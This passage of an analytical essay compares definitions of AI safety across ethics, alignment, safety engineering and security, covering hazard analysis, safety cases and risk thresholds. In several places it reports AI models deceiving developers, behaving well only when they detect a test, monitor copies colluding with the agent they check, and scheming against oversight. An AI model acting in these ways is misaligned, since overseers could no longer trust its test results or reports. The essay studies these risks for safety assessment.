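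To compare how well the definitions serve to reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The broad community chooses projects to fund and experts to consult based only on how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two exclude some projects and experts in advance. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report similar experiments on today's models, and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They also worry that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They think AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences.

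The comparison favours the broad community from the start because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that this community chooses its projects well. Anyone who chooses well from a full list of projects will do at least as well as someone who chooses from part of it, but a real community might follow fashion or publicity. Their point about explanation doesn't rely on this assumption, and seems to me the stronger of the two.

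### Concept creep

Safety engineers have also seen the meaning of "safety" widen, but from another starting point. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes its title from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. The word later came to cover milder acts, such as unrepeated ones (vertical creep), and new kinds of behaviour, such as abuse online or between adults at work (horizontal creep).

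Fearnley and Habli start from safety science's common definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have built this idea into standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The definition doesn't require zero risk, and how much risk is acceptable depends on the industry and the use.

Fearnley and Habli find that the concept of safety has spread horizontally to two new subjects, systemic injustice and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an irreversible collapse). The British government's AI Safety Institute, for instance, counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The concept has also spread vertically to less severe harms, mostly in mental health. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with severe psychological injury such as trauma, whereas some AI researchers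 now include anxiety, loneliness and overdependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this spread to the technology. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules in closed settings, but a chatbot can adapt to each user and reach millions of people.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in a wider definition. Assessors who consider many kinds of harm together can notice how the risks interact. A wider definition also puts pressure on developers to state which harms they mean when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The second benefit is more a hope than a finding, because Fearnley and Habli give no example of a safety case that became clearer in this way.

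The drawbacks of expanding the definition of AI safety are overload and quarrels within the field. After the British government's 2023 AI summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and save the jobs of laid-off workers. Other researchers object to including existential risk and do not want their work associated with effective altruism or longtermism. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, and ask people to state which definition they are using.

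Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists of selected quotations, with no count of how usage changed over time. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. People worried about superintelligence never started from IEC 61508, so "AI safety" may have had two separate meanings from early on, rather than the single, stretched meaning that Fearnley and Habli see.

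### Five cases

The definitions give different answers about particular failures. The table applies each one as written, and individual researchers may of course disagree.

| Case | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Traditional safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring model | Yes | No | No, or only marginally |
| A chatbot that worsens a user's mental health | Yes | No | If the injury is severe |
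| Theft of model weights | Depends on the aim | If the model is dangerous enough | As a possible cause of harm |
| A crash caused by a perception error | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model that deceives its developer | Yes | Yes | If injury or damage could follow |

Ethics researchers would say that a hiring model that discriminates belongs to their field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that algorithmic bias is one of the subjects that most distinguish ethics papers from safety papers. A traditional safety engineer would say that nobody was injured and nothing was damaged, and a security engineer would see no attacker. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, classed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly.

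The engineers would treat the chatbot as a safety matter if it caused trauma, but they have traditionally left out milder harms such as low mood or loneliness. An alignment researcher might take an interest if training had rewarded the chatbot for keeping people talking, because its behaviour would then differ from what its developers intended. Someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes would still assign the case to a different field.

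Suppose someone steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Security engineers would call this a security problem because it involves an adversary. Lin and colleagues would agree, since they define safety by unintended harm, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, likewise assigns intentional misuse to security. Under the Safety Conception, guarding the weights would count as safety if the aim were to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but not if it were to protect a trade secret. The frontier developers' definition includes securing highly capable systems, so a company could treat the theft as a safety problem while sending the hiring model to its ethics team.

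**The crash** is the engineers' standard case, with a physical injury and a technical cause. Many AI safety researchers would also count it as AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found terms for errors on unfamiliar inputs in the safety papers but not in the ethics papers. People who define the field by extinction risk would not count it. A security engineer would ask whether someone had altered a road sign to fool the car's camera.

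Many alignment researchers treat deception by a model as the central case, because a model that hides what it is doing could also hide something much worse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that harm from autonomous agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. That may be too strong. An engineer would have good reason to care about a model's lie, even without counting it as an injury, because test results are poor evidence of safety if the model behaves differently during testing.

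Traditional engineers and people worried about extinction both define AI safety narrowly, but they treat opposite cases as central. Agreeing to keep the definition narrow would therefore not settle whether crashes or deception belong in the field.

### The case for a narrow definition

People who want a narrow field usually argue that if advanced AI could kill everyone, preventing that matters more than any other work on AI, and the field's name should make this clear to funders and recruits. Nate Soares (2022), in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, rejects "prevent all harms from AI" as the goal. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Hiring bias does not affect whether a system is safe by this definition. The threshold permits enormous risk, but Soares thinks that anyone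 who could meet it with a very useful system would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the risk much further.

Talent is also scarce. A commenter on Soares's post argued that leading AI researchers are not interchangeable, and that the second-best candidate for a job is often much worse than the best. The commenter was talking about people who make AI more capable. If the same is true of safety research, a broad label could lead a few gifted people who joined the field because of extinction risk to spend their careers on problems that others could have solved.

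The argument from methods doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Someone who can audit a hiring system may be unable to judge a proof about how a planning agent behaves, and the reverse is just as likely. Fearnley and Habli accept that even imperfect distinctions could help people assign responsibility and fit their methods to the problem. They also cite a warning that companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress when researchers confuse safety with other desirable properties.

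In reply to the argument from priorities, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority in a broad field. It should still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it will not. Their logic is right, but nobody has reliable figures for how much a given project lowers the chance of extinction, so it is hard to compare such a project with one that spares some job applicants an unfair rejection. Without those figures, the people who control a broad field's money would probably rely on their existing beliefs, as they do now.

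The arguments from talent and methods are easier to answer, because a broad field of AI safety could have specialities, as medicine does. Cardiologists and psychiatrists train differently and review different papers, but both belong to medicine.

The definition matters partly because it affects who gets money and influence. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, notes in a position paper that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. It argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable places it above democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. A donor can reasonably choose to fund one risk, but the case for the broad definition is stronger in politics. A government that invites "AI safety experts" to advise it on AI as a whole should hear from people who know about the harms already happening.

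### The search for a new name

Most of these arguments would be compatible with treating AI safety as a broad field with named specialities, as long as each speciality could keep its name. But people worried about extinction have tried several names for theirs without much success.

David Krueger, a Montreal professor and member of that community, says in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that "AI safety" came into use around 2015. He interprets this as an attempt to make work on extinction respectable by grouping it with things like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The attempt partly succeeded, but the term no longer showed which risk a person worked on. When Krueger later became a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, used the title "AI safety researcher" and not "AI existential safety researcher".

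Some people therefore preferred "AI alignment". The writer of a LessWrong forum question, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, wanted to separate existential risk from the ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to mean, but had seen this preference only among people from the forum's own circle. Others chose "existential safety". Critch and Krueger (2020) used this term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examined 29 research areas for their possible benefit to human survival.

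The meaning of "alignment" soon widened too. By 2022 Soares preferred it to "safety" but expected to need another word soon. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that developers of language models had begun to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what people want. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that people working on problems such as hiring bias were unlikely to adopt. A post published by MIRI (2023), Yudkowsky's institute, wrote "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", presumably because readers still needed the older word. Landau-Taylor (2025) reports in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the new name did not catch on. The only widely understood name for the group is now "AI Doomers", which its opponents invented and many members dislike.

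The terms "AI safety" and "alignment" have partly swapped meanings. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. "AI safety" is once again a common shorthand for work on extinction risk, although it also covers other concerns.

Landau-Taylor, a critic of the movement, blames rival groups for taking each name to borrow its authority. For "safety", Krueger's explanation that the community itself widened the term seems more likely, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from people within the field and dealt with ordinary accidents. Developers may have adopted "alignment" simply because they needed a word for a problem with language models, which could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions.

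The renaming comes closest to monopolization among Gieryn's three occasions for boundary-work, since monopolization means excluding rivals who use the same title. (The earlier adoption of "AI safety" looks more like expansion, because a small group took up a word that engineers already used.) But the Edinburgh anatomists kept the word "science" and excluded the phrenologists, while the people worried about extinction gave up the disputed word. This group had no university chair or learned society to enforce its own meaning. It is also unclear who the original members were. Krueger's community sees car crashes and hiring bias as later additions, whereas Fearnley and Habli, who start from the engineers' standards, count extinction among the additions.

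## Is alignment the same thing as safety?

Most safety engineers who have examined the question say that alignment is not the same thing as safety. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, alignment research counts as AI safety whenever it aims to reduce harm. The engineers make a narrower objection, that showing a system does what people intend is not enough to show that it is safe.

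Khlaaf (2023) makes the complaint most fully in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits published on 7 March 2023. A copy posted to a preprint server in June 2026 has the same date and no note of revision. The report's argument is therefore about the AI of early 2023, and its examples are models such as GPT-3.

### Requirements and safety properties

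Khlaaf starts from a routine engineering distinction. A system requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves, while a safety property describes a harm it must not cause. Engineers record safety properties as safety requirements.

Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car with a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. Under the matching safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that gets into the correct lane by making a cyclist brake harder than that meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

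Khlaaf takes value alignment to mean designing AI so that its goals and behaviour match human values, and classes it as a kind of system requirement because it describes what people want from the system. Safety engineers ask who could get hurt even if a system meets its specification perfectly, and what happens if it fails. Khlaaf argues that developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by equating it with the system doing what people intend.

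The strength of this objection depends on what "alignment" means. Many researchers use it to mean getting a model to do what its user or developer intends. The objection is strong against this definition, because the cyclist is neither the user nor the developer. Other researchers mean alignment with human values in general, which presumably include not hitting cyclists. Khlaaf replies that even a well-meant specification needs a risk assessment, since complex systems cause harms that nobody foresaw. That seems right, but it concerns what counts as evidence of safety, and someone who defines alignment broadly could accept it. Alignment researchers have also studied part of the problem in their work on negative side effects.

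*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with defence in mind, reflects the distinction between alignment and safety in its top-level claim that a system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers have to support both parts of that claim.

### Hazard analysis, step by step

Engineers look for harms that a specification leaves out by means of hazard analysis. One widely used version is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to an AI coding agent that a frontier developer uses inside the company. They pieced together a typical developer from public documents, so the analysis does not describe any particular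 firm. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list outcomes that the developer would find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.
2. **Hazards.** They look for states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One is that the safeguards don't match what the model can actually do.
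3. **Constraints.** They turn each hazard into a rule. Safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities. If they fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.
4. **Unsafe commands.** They map who controls what, and ask when each command, or its absence, would be dangerous. For example, the oversight team might shut the agent down only after it has done the damage.
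5. **Causes.** They ask why that could happen. Perhaps the team needs approval from a slow committee, or the alert is waiting in a queue.
6. **Evidence.** They decide what would show that the constraints hold in practice, such as the share of the agent's sessions that the company monitors and the time between an alert and an intervention.

The late shutdown could happen even if the committee, the alert and the off switch all worked as designed. The analysts also don't need to know why the agent was doing damage, since a hazard can have any cause.

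### What 99.9 percent can hide

The following example is invented. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions an hour and 99.9 percent of them are what its users intended. That leaves one deviation an hour. Most deviations are harmless, but one in 1,000 is dangerous:

1,000 actions × 0.001 deviations per action × 0.001 dangerous failures per deviation = 0.001 dangerous failures an hour

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose the level based on the risk at hand and the risk they are prepared to accept (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). For functions that operate continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The weakest level, SIL 1, covers rates from 0.000001 to just under 0.00001. A driver-assistance engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*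 (2026) aims for a much stricter 0.00000001.

| | Dangerous failures an hour | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|
| Invented AI system | 0.001 | 1,000 hours (six weeks) |
| Upper limit of SIL 1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| Driver-assistance target | 0.00000001 | 100 million hours (11,000 years) |

The hypothetical system exceeds the limit for the weakest level by a factor of 100. If the share of deviations that are dangerous stayed the same, the system would have to act as intended in more than 99.999 percent of its actions to get under that limit, and in 99.999999 percent to meet the driver-assistance target.

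The comparison gives only a sense of scale. Safety integrity levels apply to specific safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown or railway signalling, and most AI systems don't perform one. "Dangerous" also means something different for a train than for software that books meeting rooms.

The share of actions that go as intended is also a poor measure of danger by itself. If only one deviation in a million were dangerous, the same 99.9 percent would mean 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour, which is within SIL 1. Two systems with the same alignment score could differ a thousandfold in how often they endanger someone.

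Now suppose a system never deviates from its instructions. A delivery company asks it for the fastest legal routes, and it plans 1,000 an hour. Some of them take vans past a primary school as the children arrive, and one route in a million ends in a serious crash that a slower route would have avoided. That is again 0.001 an hour. Training the system to follow instructions more closely would change nothing, but a rule keeping vans off that street at that time would help a lot.

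An alignment researcher could fairly call this misalignment with the company's real values. But somebody still has to think of the school, and hazard analysis is a method for doing that.

### The "safety revisionism" charge

Khlaaf made a broader charge in April 2025 with Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing what it refers to. Their main concern is military AI.

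| Term or practice | In safety engineering | What they say has replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm to people, the environment and critical assets | Alignment with intentions, and limits on dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a risk threshold set beforehand | A way of setting the target, or support for a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" |
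| Testing | Tests against the requirements of one application | General benchmarks and capability evaluations |

The effect on risk thresholds matters most to their argument. They describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

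Nobody has settled on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies have therefore ended up deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. A company that promises its model won't cause a catastrophe gives no figure to test that promise against. A defence official who sees the term "safety case" may assume that a system meets the usual military standards and approve something much less reliable. Because military and civilian standards influence each other, the lower threshold could then spread to power grids and policing.

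The military setting also shows Khlaaf's original distinction most clearly, because a targeting system can do exactly what its commander intends and still kill civilians. Whether those deaths are acceptable is a legal and political question that can't be settled by measuring how well the system obeys.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI lacks numerical risk thresholds. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues could not find an established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, so the committees that write functional-safety standards have no established standard to apply. Khlaaf and Myers West have weaker support for their claim that revised vocabulary has lowered military thresholds. Their paper describes Israel's use of poorly tested AI to select targets in Gaza, but does not show that anyone approved those systems because of what AI companies mean by "safety". The belief that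 America must beat China to military AI, which the paper also criticises, could lower thresholds without any change of vocabulary. Starr's limit was also an engineer's recommendation, so technologists helped choose the numbers in the nuclear era too.

The charge is also clearly monopolization in Gieryn's sense, but that doesn't make it wrong. Someone buying a system for an air force needs to know which kind of safety case the supplier means.

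### The alignment side's reply

Hazard analysis works best when engineers know what a system is for and where people will use it. That makes it harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which might write a poem, a contract and the code for a water pump, than to an airbag, which has a single purpose.

Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately. Engineers of self-driving cars already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Assessing each use would work well for a hospital that buys a model to summarise patient notes. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model to everyone, or to a company whose agent chooses its own subtasks. Khlaaf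 would presumably say that nobody should rely on such a system for anything critical. That position is consistent, but it provides no way to assess the developer's decision.

The reply about failure rates is stronger. The figure of 0.001 an hour is useful only if the system fails about as often in use as in testing. Unlike a worn valve, a language model might be able to detect when it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, a million test actions without a failure would be poor evidence of how often it will fail in use.

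Strategic behaviour would also weaken the protection engineers get from adding backups. Two independent checkers that each miss one dangerous action in 100 will together miss one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model could share a blind spot and together still miss one in 100, and if they cooperated with the agent they were checking, they could let every dangerous action through. Engineers already know about the problem of shared blind spots. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a telecoms engineer recommends that separate AI systems produce the working code and the guardrails around it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people testing their own code.

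Engineers stopped treating software faults as random long ago. Khlaaf points out that a bug has a definite cause in the design, so safety standards require more rigorous development for more critical software instead of counting breakdowns, as they would for a valve. But a bug doesn't try to hide from testers, as a misaligned model might. Khlaaf also accepts that many rigorous development techniques, such as formal verification, do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

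Extinction risk is also difficult to fit into British safety regulation, which asks companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" and so lets them stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they gain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest that this rule helps with catastrophes whose severity seems infinite. It's hard to see how, because if the loss were infinite, no cost of reducing it would be disproportionate and the company could never stop. The rule needs a finite estimate of the loss and an estimate of its likelihood, and people disagree about both.

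### Does hazard analysis work on frontier models?

Carlucci and colleagues give the best available answer, partly because they report which methods they rejected. Fault trees trace an accident back to failed parts, so they can miss a gradual loss of control in which no part fails. Hazard and operability studies, common in chemical plants, assume a clear design intent and no adversary. Estimating the probability of each step towards disaster was not feasible either, because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a base rate.

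They kept STPA and two other methods. One checks early design documents for gaps, and they used it on the safety frameworks that developers publish. It turned up about 50 items. For instance, the public documents named someone with authority to expand the use of a model, but nobody with authority to cut it back. (Such a person may exist inside the company.)

The other method is to study how ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards without anything failing. In one pattern, a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. In another, staff grant exceptions, drop alerts that never seem to catch anything and review more changes with the same number of people. Each adjustment is sensible, but they all weaken the controls at the same time.

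This largely answers the objection about unbounded systems, at least for models that a company uses internally. Although the model is general-purpose, the analysts drew the boundary around one company and one kind of work, a boundary that a publicly released model doesn't have.

The objection about strategic failure still partly holds. STPA can identify a late shutdown as dangerous whatever the agent's motives, but the method for studying ordinary work assumes that everyone involved is doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would break this assumption. They also had no data from inside a company, so they can't say which of the hazards they identified occur in practice, and they deliberately did not rank them. A developer can use their analysis to decide where to add controls, but not to determine whether the remaining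 risk is 0.001 or 0.00001 an hour.

Some engineers have gone further and described the alignment researchers' central worry in engineering terms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under control, which makes loss of control a familiar subject for system safety engineers. Similarly, Feakins and colleagues treat alignment training as one way to reduce a risk. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Engineers would call what remains residual risk, which someone has to reduce further or take responsibility for accepting. The hypothetical system above would still be ten times over the SIL 1 limit after a tenfold improvement.

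### Safety cases

Safety engineers and alignment researchers now both use safety cases, but so far this has mostly given them a more specific subject to disagree about instead of bringing them together.

A safety case has a top claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each of those. For the coding agent, the top claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe for writing internal software at one company for the next six months. The argument might be that the agent cannot change live code without human approval, and that the oversight team can stop it in time. Access logs and timed shutdown drills could serve as evidence. A good case also lists possible defeaters, or reasons to doubt a step. For example, reviewers might approve changes without reading them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter version of the method, with deductive steps and explicit attention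 to counterclaims.

Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Alignment researchers took up the idea in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) listed sixteen arguments a developer could use and rated each on practicality, maximum strength and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expected early cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model is safe because it can't do anything sufficiently dangerous. They warned that this argument would stop working as models improved, and that developers would then have to show that a model with dangerous abilities would not use them to cause unacceptable harm.

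#### What safety engineers say is wrong with them

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York call the alignment researchers' work on safety cases immensely influential but find serious faults in it. They mainly object that developers tend to build a safety case at the end, around tests of a finished model. Engineers begin one at the start of development and keep it up to date until the system retires. Aircraft, for example, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, rather than because they didn't crash in tests.

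For an AI developer, this would mean recording how decisions about training data and model design affected each hazard. Otherwise a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also argue that if developers justify safety cases by their record in aviation and nuclear power, they can't claim that record for a version that leaves out the methods used there.

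They list smaller errors too. One template gave evidence for the claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. An influential paper recommended "risk cases", which Britain's Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected. Some definitions count only catastrophic harm, which makes it unclear whether a badly specified goal is a hazard before the damage reaches billions of dollars.

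The complaint about timing matters most because it affects what developers do, not just how they write it up. But York's own worked example shows how hard the alternative is. Its top claim, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", names no particular use or setting, so the alignment researchers' point about general-purpose models also applies to engineers' safety cases.

#### DeepMind's case

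A more detailed test comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers, including the safety-case specialist Robin Bloomfield, spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

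They found that the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included tools and memory. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis. The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in use.

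The reviewers also attacked DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike example is good, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold.

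They were otherwise fair to DeepMind, praising it for publishing an unusually explicit argument and saying that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it only as research. If it was research, some of the missing documents are much easier to excuse.

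If developers accepted these corrections, safety engineers might control the method while AI companies applied it to their own models, an arrangement similar to Abbott's intellectual jurisdiction. Engineers would still depend on alignment researchers for much of the evidence, since a timed shutdown drill doesn't show whether a model is hiding something.

Even a well-made safety case may not help the person who has to decide. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents will produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody fully understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, challenge it, predict what would follow from it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

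Barrett and colleagues' main example is an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The company's engineers would need a safety case for the model as part of their own safety case, much as an aircraft maker needs documents from the engine's manufacturer. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases for this purpose.

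## What separates AI security from AI safety?

Writers usually separate AI security from AI safety by intent, direction or the property at stake. The distinction by intent assigns accidents to safety and adversaries to security. The distinction by direction defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as the reverse. The distinction by property defines safety as freedom from harm, and security as keeping systems and data confidential, intact and available.

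A worn brake is a safety problem and a stolen password is a security problem by any of these tests. In many AI cases, the tests give different results, and the intent test gives no clear result when a model attacks someone without any human telling it to.

### Accident or adversary

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University give the fullest recent statement of the intent test. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while staying confidential, intact and available. Misaligned objectives, software bugs and bias are therefore safety problems, while model theft, poisoned training data and deliberate misuse are security problems.

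They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. But if Eve changes the message on purpose, she can calculate a matching checksum, and Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice has to attach a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have.

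The analogy supports the claim that different causes only sometimes call for different defences, which is slightly weaker than Lin and colleagues' conclusion that safety and security need different toolboxes. The authentication code would also reveal ordinary noise, so Alice could detect both problems with the security tool, though she would have to share a key.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give a better reason to care about intent, which is that it changes the mathematics. Safety engineers can often work with averages:

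expected loss = the sum, over all inputs, of (probability of the input × loss it causes)

Security engineers have to plan for the worst case:

worst-case loss = the largest loss from any input that an attacker could supply

The hourly failure rates that safety engineers use are of little help against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests an hour, and the wording of one request in a million causes the agent to delete a database. This will happen by accident about once in 1,000 hours, but an attacker who knows the wording can make it happen on the first try.

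For the same reason, security researchers may dismiss a defence after a single successful attack, while safety researchers may still value it. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A determined person may be able to remove a watermark, but it still informs readers in the many cases where nobody tries.

The intent test is weak because somebody has to know what the user meant. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) calls the division by intent conventional but not universal, and describes how it blurs. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to push, for instance by telling the model that they will lose their jobs if it doesn't help, and a fraudster could type the same sentence. Qi and colleagues give another unclear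 case, people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay.

### Which way the harm travels

The direction test avoids questions about motive. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) takes a short version from the assurance specialists Bloomfield and Rushby. In their version, safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system.

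Zhao, of Wuhan University, has a practical reason to want a clear test. Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Zhao proposes using *anbao* for security. Russian also has a single word for both. Qi and colleagues describe how this mattered when American officials considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries. The officials could often share safety techniques, but sharing security techniques might have exposed weaknesses in American systems, so they had to specify clearly which they meant.

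Intent and direction can give different answers even without AI. If a flood destroys a data centre, the environment has harmed the system, so by direction it is a security problem, although there is no adversary. Qi and colleagues avoid this result by describing security as protection against *malicious* outsiders, but that makes the distinction depend on intent again.

A single incident can also involve both harm to a system and harm from it. In Zhao's examples, a cyberattack disables a train's brakes, and an emergency maintenance password that engineers added for safety gives attackers a new way in. Whether a harm is a safety or a security problem also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If an AI agent works on a company's files, an engineer could reasonably count those files as part of the system or as part of its surroundings.

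### Harm, or confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. Qi and colleagues apply all three to AI. Users' conversations with a chatbot should stay confidential, training data and model weights should keep their integrity, and the service should remain available when someone floods it with requests.

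None of these properties is defined in terms of injury. For example, many companies give their chatbots hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and some treat the prompt as a trade secret. If a secret prompt leaks, confidentiality has failed even if nobody is harmed. But Rescorla cites advice from the security organisation OWASP that companies should not regard a system prompt as secret. For a company that follows this advice, the same leak isn't a security failure.

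The owner's policy thus helps to decide what counts as a breach. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, builds an argument about AI companies on this point, and contrasts safety with security in three respects:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy that the system's owner writes |
| Scope | The whole system, including its users | The boundaries in the policy, often around one component |
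| When the work is done | When the remaining risk is tolerable | Never, because attackers adapt |

Singhal concludes that the "safety frameworks" of frontier AI developers are closer to security than to safety. The developers set the limits themselves, then mainly check whether the model stays within them. A company could fully comply with its framework while people using the model came to harm.

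The criticism of the companies is fair, and resembles Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Calling the result "security" is less convincing, because a carmaker that chose how many deaths to tolerate would be doing safety badly, not security. Singhal also accepts that the contrasts are analytical and that engineers can secure a whole system as well as one component.

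### Two fields that grew up apart

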